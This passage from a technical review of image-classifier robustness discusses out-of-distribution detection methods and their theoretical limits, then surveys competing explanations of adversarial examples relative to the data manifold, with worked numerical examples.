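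Researchers can fix some weaknesses of the Mahalanobis distance without using OOD images. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces many of its errors to the length of the feature vector, which strongly affects the distance and can make OOD images with short vectors look familiar. Dividing every vector by its length improves detection across many networks. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) find the ordinary distance effective for far-OOD images but unsatisfactory for near-OOD ones. They combine it with the distance to the nearest training images, a measure that doesn't assume features follow a bell curve.

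In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used the geometry of a network's training features, such as how tightly each class clusters, to predict which detectors would suit it. They fitted the prediction on one network design and applied it to another. The gap between the best detector on the predicted shortlist and the best available detector was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. This weakens the claim that one can't choose a good distance without OOD data. But the user still has to pick from the shortlist, and no detector on it can recover features that the network never learned.

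### Epistemic uncertainty and the infinite-data limit

Another reply is to split uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as with the cat-and-dog photograph, where two labels fit equally well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having seen enough data to know which model is right. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) states the common view that, in theory, only unusually high epistemic uncertainty can reveal an OOD input.

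One can estimate the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty by comparing the predictions of many plausible networks, each with its own weights. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, which for two classes is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

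Suppose two networks both give the cat-and-dog photograph an even split. The total entropy and the networks' average entropy are then both 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. For the aeroplane, one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives "dog" 0.99. Their averaged prediction is again an even split, with a total entropy of 1 bit, but each network's entropy is 0.08 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.92 bits. The networks' disagreement therefore distinguishes two images that confidence could not.

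Li and colleagues reply with a thought experiment. As the classifier sees more photographs of cats and dogs, fewer settings of its weights remain plausible. With infinitely many photographs, only one setting remains, so there are no plausible settings left to disagree and epistemic uncertainty is zero for every image. It is zero even for a photograph of an aeroplane, which the classifier has no label for. Epistemic uncertainty therefore does not measure whether an input is OOD.

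They also tested this on real data, using fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet and estimating the uncertainty in the weights of a final layer that sorted images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection got worse, until it was nearly as poor as with a single set of weights.

Epistemic uncertainty can shrink to zero in the infinite-data limit and still distinguish unfamiliar inputs at every finite training set size. Suppose that after n photographs it is 1/n for a typical pet and 100/n for an aeroplane. The aeroplane's uncertainty is always 100 times higher, so a detector that ranks images by epistemic uncertainty is perfect for every finite n. Similarly, the uncertainty in simple linear regression shrinks everywhere as data accumulate but stays larger far from the data. Li and colleagues' plots show the confidence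 of the averaged prediction, which reflects both aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement among the predictions being averaged. The aleatoric part doesn't shrink, so it gradually masks the disagreement. Their experiment shows that averaging helps less as data grow, but not that disagreement on its own ranks images badly.

Epistemic uncertainty about a model's output may also remain outside the training data, even with infinite data, as *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out. For example, if a feature is zero in every pet photograph and large in every picture of an aeroplane, no number of pet photographs can determine its weight. Li and colleagues' limit therefore applies only if the data determine the model's behaviour everywhere, including where there are no data.

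Neither point shows that epistemic uncertainty works well in practice. A model's behavior where it has no data depends heavily on the assumptions built into it. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) computed this uncertainty exactly for infinitely wide networks and found that it was not always suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

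Li and colleagues' experiments mostly concern classifiers, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any method can learn to detect OOD inputs from in-distribution examples alone. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, is an extended version of their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They consider a collection of situations, each of which pairs an in-distribution with an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable for the collection if a single algorithm, without being told which situation it is in, approaches the best achievable error in every situation as the number of training examples grows.

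Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable without some restriction on the distributions involved. The training distribution and the OOD distribution may both be able to produce the same image. The detector should accept that image if OOD images are rare when the system is in use, and reject it if they are common. The training data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can get both right.

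Fang and colleagues prove that even without such overlap, detection is not learnable, under mild conditions, for families of detectors with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way, and it is finite for most neural networks of a fixed size. Detection is not learnable because any finite training set fits many situations. If a set of pet photographs contains no hairless cats, hairless cats may be familiar animals that the sample missed or an unfamiliar kind that the detector should flag. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* proves a negative result that holds even without the limit on VC dimension, and even if the number of examples needed may differ between situations.

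Detection becomes learnable under stronger conditions. Fully connected networks can succeed if familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ of CIFAR-10's size, so a guarantee that depends on ever more examples has little practical value. If the number of possible in-distributions is finite, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one detector can come as close as desired to the best possible performance both at accepting familiar inputs and at rejecting every kind of OOD input that might appear with them. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from familiar ones in meaning and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

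*A Closer Look* gives a simple detector for the learnable case, in which a minimum distance τ separates the two distributions. It accepts an input only when the input lies within τ of a training example. The detector never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training examples cover more of the familiar distribution. However, covering that distribution could take an enormous number of images, and the method requires knowing τ in advance.

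These theorems only partly support Li and colleagues. They limit every score computed from familiar data alone, so replacing confidence with another such score does not remove the limits. Fang and colleagues also present their positive results as theoretical support for several existing methods, including Hendrycks and Gimpel's use of confidence.

### A separate score for familiarity

Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Meinke and Hein's weighted average includes this probability, as 1 − p(in|x). Both sides therefore agree that a system should estimate it, but they disagree about whether to include it in the confidence score or report it separately, and about whether it can be estimated without knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

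Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on the classifier's probabilities were the best at catching misclassified images. There is therefore a case for using confidence to catch doubtful labels and a separate score to catch unfamiliar images.

The most direct way to get a second score is to give the classifier an extra output for "none of these". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The extra output worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They consider it useful only when the examples represent what the system will encounter, which is hard to ensure for a self-driving car.

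*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) instead uses a second network to judge familiarity. This network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the system withholds the classifier's answer unless enough ImageNet training images have similar lists. The test images were all new photographs of ImageNet's classes. For a classifier with a baseline accuracy of 70%, withholding answers achieved about 45% of the greatest possible gain in accuracy when a DINOv2 network judged familiarity, and 19% when a smaller network trained on labels did. Both figures are averages over different shares of withheld answers. The experiment shows that unfamiliar-looking images are more often misclassified, but it doesn't test the method on new classes.

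*Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that detecting unfamiliar inputs without labels fails when what the network learns has no statistical connection to the classes. For example, a network that learned only to recognise backgrounds would accept a fox on a lawn as familiar if the dogs in its training images had also stood on lawns. Density models can fail too, as Glow did on images of house numbers.

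### Larger models and the cases that matter

Another reply is that these failures are shrinking as models improve. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Among 54 models, confidence usually detected unfamiliar inputs better when the model was more accurate, though the relationship was looser above about 75% accuracy. Training also matters apart from accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of the same 50-layer network that differ only in their training. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that raised accuracy further through strong regularisation.

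Recent results are much better than Li and colleagues' average of over 60%. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested a large pretrained classifier, EVA02-L, with 21 detectors and reported the best detector's result for each set of OOD images. FPR@95 was 1.2% on photographs of plants, 21.2% on textures and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because in practice one has to choose a detector before seeing the results. The ImageNet-OOD figure is also less reliable because the dataset comes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which EVA02-L had trained, so many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes had probably appeared in training. Li and colleagues had already noticed a sudden rise in AUROC for models pretrained on that collection.

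Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They found 655 validation images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, but is labelled "electric ray". EVA02-L's best detector accepted 65.0% of these images as familiar. They are harder than typical unfamiliar images because people had already mistaken them for known classes. They also come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector can't separate them by photographic style.

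The same study shows that the detectors lacked information about the unfamiliar classes. Some networks learn to match images with text and classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. With only the 1,000 known names, the best of these networks accepted 71.8% of the mislabelled images. This fell to 51.3% when the researchers added names of similar things suggested by a language model, and to 6.0% when they added the correct names. The network could tell the fish apart once it was given the right name. This matches Li and colleagues' finding that useful features often exist but a detector can't identify them without information about what it should detect.

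Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on which unfamiliar inputs a system receives and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. The detector misses about one OOD image if they are as easy as the plants, and 65 if they are as hard as the mislabelled images. In both cases it also flags about 495 familiar images. A photo-sorting service could tolerate 65 errors, but a hospital could not if each one were a missed disease.

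## The view that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

The altered dog photograph looks to people like any other photograph of a dog, so it is harder to recognise as unfamiliar than the aeroplane. Many researchers nevertheless treat it as an unfamiliar input. In their view, training determines a classifier's behaviour only along the data manifold. Far more directions lead off the manifold, and along these the output is more or less arbitrary and can change steeply. An attacker only has to find a steep direction and take a short step along it. Several defences use this idea by moving an input back towards the manifold before classifying it.

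### From rare pockets to tilted boundaries

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep networks and interpreted them as rare pockets of error among correctly classified images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* instead attributes them to the way many small changes add up in a weighted sum. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that this can't be the whole explanation, because one can construct classes of images on which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. They point to the angle between the class boundary and the surface on which the data lie.

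Suppose that all photographs lie on a horizontal line in a plane, with cats at −1 and dogs at +1. A classifier computes x + ty, where y is the height above the line, and labels a point "dog" if the result is positive. On the line y is 0, so accuracy is perfect for any t. With t = 0 the boundary is vertical, and a dog is 1 unit from it. With t = 10 the boundary is almost horizontal, and the shortest path from a dog to it is only about 0.1 units long and runs nearly straight down.

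Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting and trace it to overfitting. Very strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, pushes the classifier towards choosing the class with the nearest average image, and adversarial examples are then at their weakest. With very little regularisation, the boundary tilts to fit the training data and strong adversarial examples appear. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) places this account closer to Szegedy and colleagues' explanation than to the linear explanation.

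Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, add that the codimension matters. This is the number of directions off the surface, and it equals the number of pixel values minus the dimension of the surface. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 with three methods and got values from 9 to 32. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so these estimates put the codimension at 3,040 or more, which gives an attacker many directions to try.

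### Weights that training never changes

A linear classifier shows one way a tilt can arise. Suppose the cat-dog classifier computes the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit as a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 values. Suppose also that 0 stands for mid-grey and that 3,000 of the values are exactly 0 in every training photograph, so only the other 72 can differ between photographs. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value it multiplies, so the 3,000 weights that always multiply 0 keep their random starting values.

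Starting weights are often drawn from a bell curve with variance 1/3,072, which gives them a standard deviation of 0.018 and an average absolute size of 0.0144. If an attacker changes each of the 3,000 grey values by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 3,000 × 0.0144 × 8/255, or about 1.35. Random changes of the same size typically shift the sum by only 0.03.

If the sum is 1 before the attack, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.73. The attack lowers the sum to −0.35, and the classifier then predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.59. The same attack would fail on a photograph with a sum of 4, where the classifier's confidence in "dog" would fall only from 0.98 to 0.93. But the possible shift in the sum grows with the square root of the number of unused values. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with the same 72 informative values, it would be about 9.7.

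This mechanism also suggests weight decay as a remedy. Weight decay is a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those that the data never affect. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.99995, then after 40,000 steps the weights that the data never affect shrink to 14% of their starting size, and the attack shifts the sum by only 0.18.

### Theorems for two-layer networks

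Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that leftover weights have a similar effect in a network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs. They assume that the data lie exactly on a flat subspace and that training changes only the first layer. Let d be the number of input values and ℓ the number of dimensions orthogonal to the data. At any point of the subspace where k of the ReLUs are on, the part of the output's gradient that points off the subspace has a length of at least

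√(kℓ / 2md)

with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. With d = 3,072, ℓ = 3,000 and half of the ReLUs on, this is 0.49. A small step off the subspace in the steepest direction therefore changes the output by at least about half the length of the step.

A steep gradient doesn't guarantee that the label changes, because the slope may flatten out before the output changes sign. In a second theorem, Melamed and colleagues construct a change to the input that flips the label. The same direction, orthogonal to the data, works for every input on the subspace, but the distance depends on the input. This distance is at most 8√2 × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ) times the size of the network's output, where k′ counts the active ReLUs that push the output towards the other label.

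At the size of CIFAR-10 images, this second guarantee is weak. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), so ℓ = 3,000 allows at most 8 hidden units. If 2 of the 8 are active and push towards the other label, the bound on the change is 46 times the output. An input whose values are around 1 in size has a length of about 55, so if the output is 1, the permitted change could be nearly as large as the image. The theorem is interesting for how the quantities scale. If k′/m and ℓ/d stay fixed, the length of a typical input grows with the number of values, but the bound doesn't.

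Melamed and colleagues also prove that smaller starting weights or weight decay reduce the gradient off the subspace. In an experiment with handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network made the network harder to fool with changes that left the subspace, but had little effect on attacks within it. The researchers leave open whether their results hold for curved manifolds. On a curved surface, the directions that lead off it differ from place to place, so training on other images may change a weight that one image doesn't affect.

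Haldar and colleagues raise a different objection, that the effect disappears with enough training. With the usual loss functions, the trained weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training image correctly, while the leftover weights don't change. In the linear example, a shift of 1.35 matters when the sum is 1 but not when the sum has grown to 10. Real training stops long before this limit, so Haldar and colleagues accept that the leftover weights may contribute, but they don't consider them the main cause.

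Their own theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained to convergence. They model the data as clusters of images, each on its own low-dimensional flat piece with a random offset in all the pixel dimensions. The gap g is the number of pixel dimensions minus the number of intrinsic dimensions. They prove that, with high probability, some change off the manifold flips the label, and that the most it alters any single pixel value shrinks towards 0 as g grows. For a fixed intrinsic dimension, the bound on this per-pixel change falls roughly as √(log g / g), so raising g from 3,000 to 300,000 lowers it about eightfold. The bound on the overall length of the change levels off instead of shrinking to 0.

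The conditions are hard to meet. With two clusters and offsets no longer than the cluster centres' signal, one condition holds only if the intrinsic dimension exceeds about 2,870, far above the estimates for CIFAR-10. However, simulations with an intrinsic dimension of 100 followed the predicted trends.

The theorem also describes a different mechanism from leftover weights. All images in a cluster share the same offset, and each cluster has one label, so the offset predicts the label. The converged network learns to use these offsets, and the attack adds a scaled-down version of the other class's offsets. This is close to the rival view that adversarial changes exploit patterns that are predictive but fragile.

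Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of adding pixels without adding information. Adding grey borders to images of handwritten digits made a network easier to fool. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 320 × 320 pixels. One estimate of the intrinsic dimension stayed between 29 and 31 while the number of values per image rose from 12,288 to 307,200. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to attacks with the same limit on the change to each value. This may partly be because the same limit allows a change five times as long at the highest resolution as at the lowest.

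Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that removing the extra dimensions does not make networks robust in practice, even though it should if those dimensions were the whole cause. They explain this with features that vary little but are needed to separate the classes. Most birds have longer wings than insects, but a hummingbird's wings can be as short as a large insect's, so the classifier also needs to check for a beak. Ordinary gradient descent quickly learns the high-variance feature, wing length, but learns the low-variance one, the beak, very slowly, so the boundary is still badly placed when training stops. Longer training and optimisers that correct for the difference in variance made networks much more robust, though the gain was smaller with batch normalisation. Haldar and colleagues call any low-variance direction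 "off-manifold", even one that carries information about the class, which stretches the original meaning of the term.

### Measuring whether adversarial examples leave the manifold

The theorems show that off-manifold attacks can exist, but they don't show that real attacks leave the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether they do on four datasets of small images: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CelebA (faces) and FONTS, which they built themselves. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. Because they generated these images, they knew the dataset's manifold exactly.

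They ran a standard attack on 1,000 test images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.3 of its range, almost ten times the usual bound for CIFAR-10. They measured how far an altered letter lay from the FONTS manifold by searching for the closest letter that the generating program could produce in the same typeface. This was almost always the original letter, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the change. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and got the same result. They conclude that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost orthogonally.

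They also give a theoretical reason. If the classifier is right and certain everywhere on the surface near an image, its loss is constant there, so the direction in which the loss rises fastest must be orthogonal to the surface.

However, random noise would also pass this test. With the typeface fixed, six numbers determine a FONTS letter, while the image has 784 values. A random change has on average 6/784 of its squared length along the surface, so its distance from the surface is about 99.6% of its length. For the 50-dimensional approximation on EMNIST, the figure is about 97%. The measurements therefore confirm that adversarial examples lie off the surface, but give little evidence that attacks tend to leave it more than random noise does.

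Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. For each class they trained a generative model, a VAE-GAN, whose encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers and whose decoder turns the list back into an image. The attack changes these numbers instead of the pixels, each by at most 0.3, until the classifier misclassifies the decoded image. Since each model had learned only one class, the decoded image should still belong to that class. On FONTS they could also use the program that generated the dataset's images.

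Such attacks were considerably harder than ordinary ones, but they succeeded on all four collections. Instead of adding a noise pattern, they might remove the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On CelebA many of the resulting faces were unrealistic, so it is doubtful whether they lay on the true manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had meanwhile used artificial data to study errors on the manifold itself.

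Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, because the data distribution could have produced these images and the classifier gets them wrong. To test this, they varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The link between the two was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly depended on the test error, except in networks trained on adversarial examples.

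Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also improved accuracy on new images, with the largest gains on FONTS when there were few training images. These results would make sense if classifiers had two separate problems, ordinary errors that more data reduces and a weakness off the manifold that more data of the same kind barely changes. If off-manifold attacks were only another form of test error, the success rates of on-manifold and off-manifold attacks should fall together.

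### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that the decision boundary comes to lie close to almost every image in two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves close to the image manifold. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it bends slightly to one side or the other around the training images, so that each is classified correctly. Neither tilting nor leftover weights explains why the boundary lies so close to the images.

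They compare the boundary to a thin metal sheet. Suppose the images lie on a horizontal plane and the boundary starts well above it. Training corrects the misclassified images by hammering the sheet down towards them, and does nothing about images already on the correct side. Where the boundary starts below the plane, the corrections push it up. Most of the force therefore presses the sheet towards the images, until only shallow dimples separate the classes.

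Shallow dimples are enough for confident classification if the logit changes steeply in the direction orthogonal to the image manifold. If it changes by 100 for each unit of distance, a dimple 0.05 deep gives an image a logit of 5, and an attacker only has to move the image a little over 0.05 to change its label. The change looks like noise because it moves the image away from all real images, including those of the target class. In this model, training on adversarial examples deepens the dimples, and the sharper bends make training harder and can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

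Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in networks with two or three inputs. For a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. That fits the model, but the distance was already small before training, so the clinging phase accounts for less of the boundary's closeness to the images.

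For larger images they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it, and measured how much of each adversarial change ran along the manifold. If an image has n values and the manifold has dimension k, a random change is about √(n/k) times as long as its part along the manifold. A larger ratio for an adversarial change means that it points away from the manifold more than a random change does. They also compared unrestricted attacks with attacks confined to the manifold.

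| Images | Values | Surface dimension | Ratio for random change | Ratio for adversarial change | Length of on-surface attack, relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which adversarial changes pointed off the surface more than random ones did. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier can handle it. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, even though attacks confined to off-surface directions needed changes only 1–3% longer than unrestricted ones. A classifier with a randomly oriented gradient would give nearly the same results, because its on-surface attacks would need to be about √(n/k) times as long as unrestricted ones. Most of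 the difference between on-surface and off-surface attacks is therefore explained by the number of off-surface directions, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell emphasise. The figures offer little support for the more specific claim that training makes those directions unusually steep.

The approximate surface was also far from the images. On average, a CIFAR-10 photograph was 7.88 away from its reconstruction, while an off-surface attack needed a change of only about 0.3. The autoencoder may capture the surface's orientation, but it can't show that a photograph started on the surface and its adversarial example left it.

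If training on adversarial examples deepens the dimples, successful attacks on the trained networks should have a larger component along the manifold. In line with this, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial examples were closer to the image manifold when networks were trained against stronger attacks. It conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

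### How many images a network is sure about

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a manifold using the network's predictions instead of the data. A network's perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all possible images to which it assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. They argue that if this set extends in nearly every direction of image space, every image lies close to it, so a small change is enough to reach it.

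To sample the set, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They then measure how the samples spread using the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in others, the ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1² + 1²) = 2. With variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates.

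The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for natural images of a class. A measure based on distances between neighbouring images gave about 20 for the natural images. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 94.8% of ordinary test images correctly but none under attack. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard 50-layer network and about 20 for natural images.

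Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more often a network withstood attacks, the lower its participation ratio tended to be, although nobody had trained these networks to reduce it. The most robust ones still had ratios of about 250. In one network that withstood attacks on 71% of test images, people could recognise samples for the horse, dog and deer classes, whose ratios were 140, 133 and 80. Samples from sets with high ratios looked like noise.

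CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, gave similar results. It scores how well an image fits a description, and Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that scored at least 0.6. The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and was about the same for a string of random letters. The size of the set therefore doesn't depend on the prompt having meaning. But a natural photograph typically scores only about 0.3 on a fitting prompt, so the set sampled for "a photo of a bedroom" leaves out typical photographs of bedrooms.

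### Correlation, a toy model and cause

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random among images with D values between 0 and 1. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so each of these directions adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the radius counts.

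With D = 3,072 and R = 19.3, which matches the range of radii in their simulation, the formula gives a squared distance of 510 for d = 10, 262 for d = 1,500 and 11 for d = 3,072. The simulated value for d = 3,072 is higher, about 50, because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its short axes. Two random images have an average squared distance of 512, so an ellipsoid with few dimensions is hardly closer to a random image than another random image is.

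The toy model does not adequately explain adversarial examples, for two reasons. First, even the closest ellipsoid is too far away, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a squared distance of only 3. Second, dimension alone does not determine the distance, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge. The radius also matters. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 would be at a squared distance of 468, almost as far as a random image.

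In the strict sense of "dimension", the set of images with confidence above 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, however robust, because confidence changes continuously with the image and any image above 0.9 is therefore surrounded by others above 0.9. Networks differ in how evenly the samples spread.

That spread depends partly on the sampling method. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. If a small adjustment to the noise is enough to reach a confidence of 0.9, the samples remain mostly noise and the ratio stays high. Larger adjustments give the samples more in common and lower the ratio. Robust networks are designed to respond less to small changes in the input, so part of the correlation could come from how the samples were made. For the truck class, Salvatore and colleagues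 repeated the distance measurement starting from natural photographs, and the results closely tracked those from noise. This supports the distances, but it doesn't show what the participation ratio would be for samples that didn't start as noise.

Two other problems make it hard to infer cause from this comparison. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a confidence of only 0.6 to 0.7, so a threshold of 0.9 selects more extreme images for them than for standard networks. Adversarial training could also lower the ratio as a side effect, while the robustness comes from something else. Testing whether the lower ratio causes robustness would require reducing the dimension directly and checking whether the network becomes more robust.

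*On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* comes closer to such an experiment. Researchers already knew that robust training aligns a network's gradients with a few of the main directions in which the data vary. The paper tests the reverse by aligning the gradients directly, and finds that this improves robustness. This is good evidence that sensitivity in other directions contributes to adversarial vulnerability. However, the reported improvement is against attacks that follow the gradient, and a network can sometimes resist these merely because its gradients have become less useful for finding adversarial examples.

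## The view that adversarial examples are errors on or near the data manifold

A cat-dog classifier with 99% accuracy misclassifies one pet photograph in a hundred, and those photographs lie on the data manifold like the rest. Some researchers think adversarial examples are mostly errors of this kind. On this view, an attacker who alters a dog photograph only has to find a nearby error, and in a high-dimensional space there is nearly always one. Others think the attacker changes faint patterns that help to tell cats from dogs. On either view, the altered photograph can fool the classifier while staying on the manifold.

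### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, drawn at random from the surface of one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point came from. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

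They then ran an attack that kept each point on its sphere. It takes a small step in a direction that raises the network's loss, rescales the point to its original length, and repeats until the network misclassifies it. The true class depends only on the point's length, so the attack can't change it. Every point on a sphere is equally likely, so the attack doesn't reach improbable inputs either. On the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

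A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on random points and still have such errors. It labels a point "outer" if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes and the α's are learned. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the network is always right there only if no α exceeds 1. On the outer sphere they add up to 1.69, so no α may be below 1/1.69, or 0.59.

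If half of the α's are 1.2 and half are 0.4, every one is wrong, but the errors average out at a random point because its length is spread over all 500 axes. The sum is about 0.80 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and it varies so little that the network is practically never wrong. But an inner point that lies exactly along an axis with α = 1.2 has a sum of 1.2, so the network classifies it as outer. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on a million points and saw much the same result. It made no errors on 20 million test points, although most of its α's were outside the correct range.

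With 50 million training points, the same network learned every α correctly, so errors on the manifold are not inevitable. The ReLU network also seemed to make no such errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, since the attack found none.

### Why the nearest error is so close

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error depends on the shape of the error region. By a theorem in geometry, for a region of a given size, this distance is greatest when the region is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off a sphere. The average distance to a cap is therefore the largest that any classifier with this error rate can achieve.

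Let the cap contain all points whose first coordinate is greater than h. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. When n is large, a single coordinate roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. One per cent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its centre, so

h = 2.33/√n

With n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. A typical point has a first coordinate close to 0, so it is only about 0.10 from the cap, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. On a circle, by contrast, 1% of the circumference is an arc of 3.6 degrees, and most points are far from it.

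For other error rates, 2.33 becomes the matching number of standard deviations. That number grows slowly as errors become rarer, so doubling the distance to 0.21 requires the error rate to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the distances were close to this limit, so on the spheres a network could move its errors much farther from typical points only by making far fewer of them.

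Other researchers have proved similar results for balls, cubes and the output of certain generative models, according to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025). The argument may not explain much about photographs, whose intrinsic dimension appears to be much lower. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, while estimates of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 run from 9 to 32. With n = 30, the formula gives a distance of 0.43, almost a third of the distance between two random points.

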